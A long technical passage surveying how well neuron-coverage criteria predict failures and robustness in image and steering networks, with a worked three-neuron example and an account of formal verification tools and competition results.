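For a given test suite, $J$ is 1 if the network gives all ten answers equally often and 0 if it always answers "8". Of the 64 correlations here, 3 were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes. A similar bias in a steering network might produce many tests that cause a left turn and few that cause a right turn.

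### Coverage and the robustness of the network

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial images. This produced a total of 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU computing.

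They measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a distance within which no change to an input will alter the network's answer. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. They compared both with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.

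Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one, on CIFAR-10, between the CLEVER score and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), which counts outputs above the range seen in training.

Testers can't tell from these figures whether one test suite will find more failures than another in the same network. All networks trained on the same kind of image received the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. A wide network, for example, may have more idle neurons than a narrow one.

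In an analysis closer to a developer's problem, Dong and colleagues compared the coverage gained by adding the adversarial images to the test set with the robustness each network gained from retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-$k$ coverage, where the correlation was negative on CIFAR-10. Some of their other correlations changed direction between network families, so results from one design may not hold for others.

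### Coverage against the gradient

If coverage is a useful guide, a tool that follows it should find about as many failures as an attack that ignores it. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated 1,000 images for each of eight networks with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, and another 1,000 with PGD, an attack that doesn't use coverage. The table shows how many images from each set the network got wrong. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from Google Street View.

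| Network | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4, digits | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5, digits | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| First SVHN network | 61.7% | 100% |
| Second SVHN network | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| Third SVHN network | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD outperformed DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks and changed individual pixels far less. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of pixel changes is somewhat unfair to DeepHunter, because it also shifts and rotates images. A slight rotation changes many pixels a great deal but leaves the picture recognisable.

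They then modified the gradient attack to limit changes in coverage during its search. It still succeeded almost every time, on every network. An attacker evidently does not need to activate new neurons, and a tester who keeps only images that raise coverage would discard many of these failures.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps to choose training images. They added 2,500 coverage-raising images to the original training set, 250 at a time, and retrained the network after each addition. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their robustness measures improved steadily. Across all networks, most correlations between coverage and these measures were below 0.4 in absolute value.

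Retraining protected networks against the kind of image used for it. On the SVHN networks, retraining with coverage-guided images raised accuracy on such images by 5 to 7 percentage points but left accuracy under PGD between 0% and 1.1%. Training on PGD images raised accuracy under PGD to between 45% and 51%, but lowered it by about 5 points on coverage-guided images and by 4 to 6 points on unaltered images.

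In 2022, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated the work with nine networks and four datasets. The replication confirmed that coverage-guided tests were less effective than gradient-based ones for finding failures and for retraining. It also confirmed that gradient-based retraining didn't repair the failures that coverage-guided tools had found. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to differences in how the tools changed images, since some of the changes were not differentiable. But when the replicating team limited the coverage-guided tools to differentiable changes, retraining still didn't repair the failures.

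This is a decent argument for using both kinds of tool, but a weaker one for coverage itself, because the same image changes might find the same failures without coverage feedback. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, examined this for a task closer to driving. They altered images of crowds and looked for sharp drops in the performance of YOLOv3, an object detector, with and without requiring that an image also raise coverage. Retraining on the several thousand failures they found helped, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement made the detector more robust.

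### Results in coverage's favour

Some criteria correlate with errors better than neuron coverage does. In a 2020 experiment, researchers tested nine pairings of network and dataset, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur on the Udacity images. For each pairing and type of alteration, they assembled 500 equal-sized test sets that mixed natural and altered inputs, and correlated coverage with the share of inputs that caused errors. Surprise coverage measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with the training data. The version that estimates how likely such activations would be in training had a moderate or stronger positive correlation for five of the nine pairings.

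The results for the steering networks are correlations for test sets of 1,000 images. The altered images in these sets had either blocked areas or different lighting.

| Network and images | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | SNAC | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, blocked areas | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| DAVE-2, lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| DAVE-2, natural only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
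| Chauffeur, blocked areas | 0.28 | −0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Chauffeur, lighting | −0.06 | −0.96 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Chauffeur, natural only | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Surprise coverage tracked errors closely when the test sets contained altered images, but hardly at all when they contained only ordinary road photographs. This is probably because it responds to the alteration. An image of a road with a black rectangle over it looks unlike the training data and also makes the network steer badly. Surprise coverage is therefore useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

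The researchers attribute the weak results on natural images to a shortage of errors. This is plausible for accurate networks, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 gets about 35% of ImageNet photographs wrong. A set of 1,000 therefore contains roughly 350 errors, yet the highest correlation for any criterion on that network was only 0.19.

Surprise coverage is also very sensitive to its settings. When the researchers lowered the upper limit of the surprise range to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, its correlation with the share of altered images fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for one digit-recognition network and from 0.71 to −0.86 for a CIFAR-10 network. They see surprise coverage and neuron-counting criteria as complementary. Neuron-counting criteria have fewer settings and behave more consistently across datasets, while surprise coverage gives better results at its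 best. They suggest combining surprise coverage with SNAC, the strongest neuron-counting criterion they tested.

### A score built from the gradient

*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes the negative results at face value and replaces coverage with a measure of robustness. It scores each test by how much worse an attacker could still make it. For a test $x_t$ made from an original $x_0$ with a budget of $\varepsilon$, the first-order loss is

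$$\mathrm{FOL}(x_t) = \max_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x - x_t,\; \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of each remaining pixel change multiplied by its gradient. Suppose a single pixel has a budget of 8 shades and each extra shade raises the loss by 0.5. If the test has already raised the pixel by 5 shades, 3 remain and the score is 1.5. If it has used all 8, the score is 0, so by this estimate the attacker cannot raise the loss any further.

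*RobOT* uses the score to select and generate images for retraining, and to judge when further testing no longer makes the network more robust. It reports a 67% increase in robustness to attack, about 51% higher than with DeepGini, which selects inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

The link to robustness is not surprising, because the score uses the same gradient as the attacks used to measure success. The score also applies only to the neighbourhood of images the team already has. If nobody has collected pictures of snow, every score can fall to zero without anyone noticing that snow is missing.

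### Whether adversarial inputs are a fair standard

Kim and colleagues reject the standard behind much of this evidence. They argue that coverage is not the same as the ability to find faults, and that adversarial inputs should not be the only basis for judging a criterion. They raise a related objection to the experiments behind NLC, the covariance-based criterion, which relied on an assumed ranking of test suites from worse to better. If that ranking is wrong, a criterion can score well by reproducing it.

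Research on code coverage partly supports the first point. The evidence linking code coverage to software quality is mixed, although Yan and colleagues treat the link as well established. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness after controlling for suite size. Requiring a correlation of 0.7 from neuron coverage therefore sets a higher standard than code coverage meets. This justifies accepting a modest positive correlation, but hardly results scattered around zero.

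The objection to adversarial inputs is also reasonable. Suppose one suite contains 100 failures that PGD produced from 100 photographs, all because the network relies too much on one texture. Another contains 30 failures caused by glare, rain or a tilted camera. The first suite has more failures, but an engineer would probably learn more from the second. A criterion that ranked the second suite higher would look bad in most of the experiments above.

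Results on natural inputs also count against coverage. The 2020 experiment found no moderate or strong correlation on these inputs for any criterion. In 2023, researchers using natural inputs likewise judged coverage criteria inadequate for building test sets that find as many faults as possible.

If Kim and colleagues are right that coverage should not be expected to predict failures, a coverage score must be evidence of something else. In ordinary code, low coverage at least shows that some lines are untested and could contain bugs. Making the same argument for a neural network would require evidence that leaving a particular neuron inactive hides a particular failure, and none of these experiments provides it.

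Coverage may be better suited to measuring the variety of a test suite than its ability to find failures. One suite of 1,000 images may draw far more kinds of response from the network than another of the same size, and a coverage score could reveal that the second consists mostly of near-duplicates. Some results support this use. In a comparison of criteria on natural inputs, those that consider relations between neurons measured test diversity better than those that treat each neuron separately, and path-based criteria correlated highly with diversity. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) also reports that some criteria are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, although a separate analysis found that their scores were not stable enough in cases where they should stay the same.

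A test suite can be varied without testing for the relevant failures. Wei and colleagues found that harmless requests raised the older coverage scores more than harmful ones did. Similarly, a driving suite could gain coverage from unusual billboards and shop fronts while containing hardly any pedestrians at night. A high score would be good evidence that the images differ, but not that the suite would reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian.

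Most of the experiments on failures and robustness are now four to seven years old, and they used small image classifiers or steering networks with designs from around 2016. Their exact correlations may not carry over to models that combine video, text and planning. But newer work has not restored the assumption that higher coverage finds more failures. Yuan and colleagues accepted that earlier neuron coverage criteria correlated little with test suite quality when they proposed NLC, and Kim and colleagues defend coverage for a different purpose.

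## Why full coverage can coexist with easy failures

A test suite can activate every neuron in a network, pass every test, and still miss a failure that a simple search would find. Part of the reason is logical and has nothing to do with how well anyone trained the network. A coverage criterion divides the network's behaviour into cells, such as "neuron 12 is active", and requires at least one test in each cell. Robustness requires an acceptable output for every input in a region. For cells $C$, a test suite $T$ and a region $R$, the conditions are

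$$\text{coverage: } \forall C\;\exists\, t \in T:\; t \in C, \qquad \text{robustness: } \forall x \in R:\; f(x) \text{ is acceptable},$$

where $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is some". A cell may contain billions of inputs, and the suite needs only one of them. If that one passes, the others may still fail, unless there is some reason to think that all inputs in the cell behave alike.

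*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, DeepConcolic, that handles coverage and robustness in separate steps. Testers write each coverage requirement as a logical formula, and a requirement of the form "there is an input for which..." counts as met once one test satisfies it. The tool generates tests to meet as many requirements as it can, then checks for adversarial inputs by looking for two tests that lie close together but get different labels. Finding no such pair shows only that this suite doesn't contain one.

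### A network with three neurons

A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x-0.60), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x-0.61), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x-0.62),$$

$$f(x) = 100\,(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3).$$

Suppose the correct output is 0 for every $x$.

| $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
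| 0.605 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.61 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.615 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0 |

The network is wrong only between 0.60 and 0.62. Above 0.60 the first neuron raises the output, above 0.61 the second lowers it again, and from 0.62 the contributions of all three cancel exactly.

With unscaled activations and a threshold of 0, the single test $x = 0.9$ activates all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%, and the test passes. The single test $x = 0.61$ activates only the first neuron, so coverage is 33%, but it finds the failure. A tester who kept only the test with higher coverage would miss the failure. Kim and colleagues likewise note that the tests that lower NLC, the covariance-based score, may be the interesting boundary cases.

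Full coverage can still miss the failure when the cells are smaller, such as the sections of each neuron's range that $k$-multisection coverage counts. Over all inputs from 0 to 1, $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 0.40, $h_2$ from 0 to 0.39 and $h_3$ from 0 to 0.38. If each range is divided into ten equal sections, ten tests at 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and so on up to 0.98 fill all thirty sections. The activations of $h_1$ are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and so on up to 0.38, one in the middle of each section, and the activations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ also fall one to a section. Every test passes, but the suite misses the failure at 0.61.

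Other methods find this failure easily. If the tester accepts errors of up to 0.1, 1.8% of inputs fail, and 100 random tests have an 84% chance of including at least one failing input. The worst input is only 0.01 away from the passing test at 0.62, so an attacker who searched within that distance of the test would find it.

The example is contrived so that its weights cancel. But training reduces errors only on the training examples, so if none of them lies between 0.60 and 0.62, the spike adds nothing to the training error and may remain. Something similar happens in real networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that just two inputs can bring LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, to 100% neuron coverage, and that a search can still find many more corner-case inputs after full coverage is reached.

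### Counting activation patterns

One response is to divide inputs into finer cells by considering all neurons together. An input's activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off, so a network with $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ patterns. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image of a car beside a stop sign activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is complete, but the tester has not tried a sign without a car, a car without a sign, or an empty road.

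Requiring the tests to cover every activation pattern would have helped with the three-neuron network. Its neurons switch on in order, so it has four patterns, and the ten tests reach only two. Covering the pattern in which only the first neuron is on requires a test between 0.60 and 0.61, where the output is wrong. But full pattern coverage doesn't guarantee that the tester will notice the error. The inputs 0.5, 0.6005, 0.62 and 0.9 cover all four patterns and give outputs of 0, 0.05, 0 and 0, so a tester who accepts errors of up to 0.1 would pass all four.

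Covering every pattern is infeasible on a real network. The version of DAVE-2 that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 82,669 neurons. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2^82,669 patterns, a number with 24,886 digits.

That limit is far too high for many networks, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed. For a single layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs and typical weights, the number of patterns is

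$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i},$$

which gives $1 + 3 = 4$ for the three-neuron network. For deeper networks with random weights, they proved that the average number of patterns grows no faster than roughly $m^d/d!$ when there are at least as many neurons as inputs, whatever the depth. Their experiments suggest that training changes the number little.

This is much less reassuring for images, which have many inputs. Hanin and Rolnick counted the patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of handwritten digits and found about $m^2/2$ for $m$ neurons. By that rule, the smallest network that Harel-Canada and colleagues used, which has 478 neurons, would have about 114,000 patterns on one slice, while the standard digit test set has 10,000 images. The full space has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Because that is more than the number of neurons, the limit that Hanin and Rolnick proved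 is again $2^{478}$, or about $10^{144}$.

Testers may not be able to work out what 100% coverage would mean. A network's activation patterns closely correspond to the regions in which it behaves as a single linear function. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) describe listing these regions as prohibitive and instead estimate their number by sampling.

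Practical criteria therefore count parts of patterns rather than whole ones. Multisection coverage of LeNet-4, with 148 neurons and 10,000 sections each, has 1.48 million targets. A test suite can cover each neuron's sections separately, but the sections can combine in up to $10{,}000^{148} = 10^{592}$ ways, and the score doesn't show which combinations were tested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* proposes counting triplets of neurons as a compromise. LeNet-5 has 651,720 triplets. On LeNet-1, 550 test inputs covered about 11.6% of the triplets. This criterion is hard to satisfy, but passing one test still doesn't show that other inputs in the same cell would pass.

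### Where adversarial and natural inputs fall

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) report a preliminary study in which adversarial inputs were spread throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while the available natural samples were very sparse in it. One test per cell would be decent evidence if most cells contained only inputs that the network handles correctly, but the study found the opposite.

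The cells may therefore be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural ones, which is how *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the argument. A cell that contains a passing test can also contain adversarial inputs that fail. Ordinary photographs, however, often land in cells of their own, as nearly all of those run through VGG-19 did. Almost every new photograph then raises the count of covered cells, whether or not the network gets it right, so the count can't help a tester find the few that the network gets wrong.

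Li and colleagues also suggest that the failures reported in earlier work came mostly from the adversarial search used alongside coverage. This explanation fits the later finding that PGD, which ignores coverage, usually beats a coverage-guided fuzzer.

Li and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images for natural inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures which combinations of values appear in one set of natural inputs compared with another, and reports results that contradict this finding. It argues that this is a fair test because covering the data is equivalent to covering the network's input layer. That is a good reason to measure input coverage, but it does little to support neuron coverage, because the criteria that Li and colleagues criticised use neurons deeper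 in the network, whose activations depend on the trained weights as well as the data.

Measuring coverage of the connections between neurons has not clearly helped either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on aviation testing, on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (rank correlation −0.54). This small check used one network and one attack, so it doesn't rule out better results elsewhere.

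### Realism, seeds and retraining

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising coverage tends to make images less natural. They show two test suites for one CIFAR-10 network, with neuron coverage of 0.29 and 0.33. The images in the second suite are visibly noisier, and their Fréchet distance from the originals is about 29 times that of the first suite. This is one selected pair, but it shows that a small gain in coverage can come with a large loss of realism.

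They also found that many of the images DeepXplore and DeepTest generated from driving scenes were completely white but kept their original labels. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a white image, so a wrong output on one is not evidence of a defect. That output may still count as a failure in the test results, and the activations the image produces may still add to coverage.

Adversarial attacks avoid this problem by limiting how far an image may change, but they cover only inputs close to images the tester already has. Downing and Bultan point out that most robustness analysis considers the region around one image at a time. They analyse several regions together and find failures away from the boundaries between classes, although one would expect failures to occur near those boundaries.

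Using coverage to choose the starting images and then running an attack around each one can still miss failures. In the three-neuron network, this combined method works for the ten tests above because one of them lies at 0.62. If every test moves up by 0.01, the tests run from 0.63 to 0.99 and still fill all thirty sections. But a search limited to a distance of 0.01 can then go no lower than 0.62, where the output is correct, so the combined method finds nothing.

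An attack can also find the same fault many times, as with the three-neuron network's failures at 0.605, 0.61 and 0.615. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore uses clustering to estimate how many distinct faults caused a set of wrong predictions.

Engineers often retrain a network on the failures that testers find. This produces a different network, and the earlier test results are for the old one. Suppose engineers want the three-neuron network to output 0 at 0.61. They could make the first neuron switch on at 0.61 instead of 0.60. The output at 0.61 would then be correct, but every input from 0.62 upwards would give −1, and all ten original tests would fail.

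Rerunning the old tests would catch that mistake, but not every mistake. Suppose instead that the three neurons switch on at 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, each 0.02 earlier than before. The output at 0.61 is now 0, and the ten original tests pass and still fill all ten sections of each neuron's new range. But the failure has moved to 0.59, where the output is now 1.

After retraining a network, a team can reuse its test images and their correct labels but must measure the results and coverage again. Coverage scores from before and after retraining may not be comparable, because each neuron's range can shift and the neuron may respond to different features. Failures used in retraining also lose much of their value as tests, because the network may have learned those images and still have the underlying weakness. A carmaker that retrains its network for a software update therefore needs to rerun its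 whole test suite and keep some failures out of training.

### Why code coverage works better for ordinary programs

In ordinary programs too, a line of code can pass one test and fail on another input. Suppose a line calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed. A test with a closing speed of 10 metres per second passes, and the coverage tool marks the line as covered. The line still fails when the closing speed is 0, because it divides by zero.

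Even so, one test can reveal more about a piece of code than about a neuron. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the value of code coverage to homogeneity, meaning that inputs that run the same part of a program either all cause an error or all avoid one. The division example is an exception, but a programmer can see from the line that zero needs its own test. Adversarial inputs are exceptions in networks, and nobody can find them by reading the weights.

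Networks are harder to repair, too. A programmer can add a check for zero without changing the rest of the program, then rerun the tests that use the changed line. Retraining, however, can change weights throughout a network. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that a failure on one input hardly helps anyone debug the network. Developers also expect a trained network to get a small share of inputs wrong, because forcing it to fit every training example can make it worse on new ones. So one wrong output, unlike a division by zero, doesn't reveal a specific mistake that someone can correct.

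Coverage cannot reveal what a network never learned. If the training images contain no overturned lorries, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, so testers would find no inactive neuron to indicate the gap. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may simply mean that the test set shares many of the training set's biases. Code coverage cannot reveal missing code either, but a reviewer can check a program against a full specification, which a driving network lacks.

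Dividing inputs into cells is more useful for estimating how often a network fails. Let $H$ be 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $Z$ be the cell that an input falls in. The variance of $H$, which determines how many labelled images a precise estimate needs, has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[H \mid Z]).$$

The variance in whether the network is right has two parts, the variation inside cells and the differences in accuracy between them. Testers can remove the second part from their accuracy estimate by sampling each cell in proportion to its size. If the network were always right or always wrong within each cell, the first part would be zero and one test per cell would be enough. Suppose instead that the network is right 100% of the time in one cell and 80% in another of equal size. The total variance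 is 0.09, of which 0.08 lies inside the cells, so proportional sampling removes only a ninth of it. Cells help much more if they separate easy images from hard ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues used activations in the network's last hidden layer to choose a representative set of images to label. They needed about half as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. The method also worked for steering angles on road images with blocked areas or altered lighting. Such an estimate can show how often a steering network goes wrong on these images. Only a proof, however, could rule out that a small change to one particular image would make the network fail.

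## What formal verification can prove about a driving network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has a given property for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. An engineer specifies the set, such as every image within two shades per pixel of a given photograph, and the property, such as "the label stays 'stop sign'". A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. If the verifier does neither before time runs out, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

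The set contains too many images to run one by one, so the verifier uses bound propagation to analyze them all together. It computes a range that contains every possible output of each neuron, using the ranges from one layer to compute those of the next. If the range for the final output lies within the property's limits, the verifier has proved the property for every image in the set.

### Bounds by hand

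The three-neuron network from the previous section, with its spike between 0.60 and 0.62, is small enough to verify on paper. Suppose the property is that the output stays within 0.1 of zero for every $x$ from 0.63 to 0.65. Over that range $h_1$ runs from 0.03 to 0.05, $h_2$ from 0.02 to 0.04 and $h_3$ from 0.01 to 0.03. Interval arithmetic combines the worst ends of these ranges. Since the output is $100(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3)$, its limits are

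$$100(0.03 - 0.08 + 0.01) = -4, \qquad 100(0.05 - 0.04 + 0.03) = 4.$$

These limits are correct but far too loose to prove the property. No input gives an output of 4, because $h_1$ is 0.05 only when $x = 0.65$, and $h_2$ is 0.02 only when $x = 0.63$. Interval arithmetic does not account for all three neurons depending on the same $x$.

Linear bounds keep $x$ in the formulas. All three neurons are on throughout this range, so each is exactly a straight line, and

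$$100\big[(x-0.60) - 2(x-0.61) + (x-0.62)\big] = 0.$$

The output is exactly 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, and the property holds.

Interval arithmetic can also prove the property if the verifier splits the input range into pieces. On a piece of width $w$ it gives limits of $\pm 200w$, so 40 pieces of width 0.0005 are enough. This takes little computation with one input. Splitting each of two inputs into 40 gives 1,600 pieces, and doing the same for the thousands of pixels in an image gives far too many to check. Good verifiers therefore tighten the bounds first and split only where necessary.

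### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds stop being exact when a neuron may be either on or off. If its total $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the verifier encloses the bent ReLU function between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Take the wider range from 0.59 to 0.63, which contains the spike, and ask whether the output can ever exceed 1.5. (It can't, since the spike's peak is 1.) All three neurons switch on somewhere in this range. The upper lines for $h_1$ and $h_3$ add up to $x - 0.59$, and the lower line for $h_2$ has a free slope $\alpha$, so

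$$f(x) \le 100\big[(x-0.59) - 2\alpha(x-0.61)\big].$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ the limit is 4, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the $x$ terms cancel and the limit falls to 2, still above 1.5.

So the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with the middle neuron off or on. If it is off, $x$ is at most 0.61, the third neuron is off too, and the output is at most 1. If it is on, the first neuron is on as well, only the third neuron's state remains uncertain, and the linear bounds again give an output of at most 1. Both cases stay below 1.5, which proves the property for the whole range. This procedure is called branch and bound. If the limit had been 0.1 instead of 1.5, the verifier could have tried $x = 0.61$, found an output of 1, and returned that input as a counterexample.

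A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually settle any such question about a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. This can take a very long time, because $n$ undecided neurons can produce $2^n$ cases.

### What the tools can settle

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The main track had 24 benchmark sets with 3,373 instances, and an extended track added six sets with 245. The networks have between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, and typical time limits in the main track run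 from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, whose slopes it tunes (the $\alpha$ above), with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 instances (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and every instance in the extended track. The same tool won a year earlier, when it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances (95%) in a main track of 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

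In 2026 the main track took in seven sets from the extended track and one built to be difficult, so the slight fall does not mean that the tools got worse. On one pair of networks that appeared in both years, which sort small pictures into 100 categories, the winner's count of settled instances rose from 129 to 160 of 200. Almost a third of the 2026 instances concern two tiny sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each, and the winner settled all of those, so the 94% does not mean that verification is nearly solved for driving.

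Much of the best tools' performance comes from splitting. The organisers included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without any splitting. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, SuperSimple settled 92 of 186 instances, while the winner settled all of them. Some of those instances originally took days to settle, and the time limit is now 116 seconds.

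How hard a network is to verify often depends more on how many inputs may change, and by how much, than on how many weights it has. The winner settled all 18 instances for the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier, but some of those instances let only a single pixel vary.

The table gives the winner's results on the sets closest to driving.

| Benchmark set | Instances | 2025: proved, refuted | 2026: proved, refuted |
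|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0, 43 | 0, 36 |
| Object detection (a small YOLO) | 72 | 61, 0 | 66, 0 |
| Traffic-sign detection | 39 | 11, 28 | 11, 28 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 9, 12 | 8, 12 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | not included | 34, 16 |

The three sign-recognition networks did poorly. Most of their layers use only weights of +1 and −1 so that the networks can run on cheap hardware. The property allows each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 shades, and only nine of the 45 instances use the one-shade budget. The 2025 winner left just two instances open, so at least seven of those nine had a counterexample, in which changing pixels by at most one shade changed the label.

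Verification results for object detection look much better, but the property being verified is lenient. It holds if at least one predicted box still matches the original object with enough confidence, so a network that also began to detect a nonexistent pedestrian would pass.

The tools can also be wrong. In 2026 the winner gave one incorrect answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a set of small transformers, while the winner proved only 123. The set's designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial inputs, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect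 results elsewhere.

Rounding can also lead to contradictory results. On the cruise-control set of 50 instances, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance counts as both proved and refuted. The likely cause is a rule that gives a counterexample full points even if the network's output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

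### Steering between clear weather and fog

Most of these image benchmarks define the set by pixel distance, which describes weather poorly. A snowflake in front of dark asphalt can brighten a pixel by 180 shades. If every pixel could change by that much, the set would include the snowy road, but also random static and pictures of almost anything else, and no network could give the same answer for all of them. Limiting the change to two shades per pixel makes a proof possible, but the set then leaves out the snowy road.

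In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, described a set that fits weather better. They worked in CARLA, where a simulated camera can take the same picture from the same spot in clear weather and in fog. They then blended the two:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{fog}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Here $p$ is a position on the road and $s$ is the strength of the fog. At each position only $s$ varies, instead of thousands of pixels, so bound propagation works well. The same analysis also covers night and low sun. In one of the simulated towns, low sun leaves the whole road in shadow.

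Ghalan and colleagues trained four small steering networks, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and the other on images from all four conditions. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons in three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They were trained to copy a larger DAVE-2-type network, which the researchers did not verify. The researchers kept the small networks shallow because, at the same number of neurons, extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

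The property comes from the geometry of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If a car with wheelbase $L$ drives at speed $v$ with a small steering error $\Delta\delta$ for $T$ seconds, it drifts sideways by about

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

At 20 mph, with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and $T = 1.85$ seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. This tolerance has a physical justification, whereas DeepTest's depended on how inaccurate the network already was. The physical tolerance also tightens with speed, and at 40 mph it would be 0.21 degrees.

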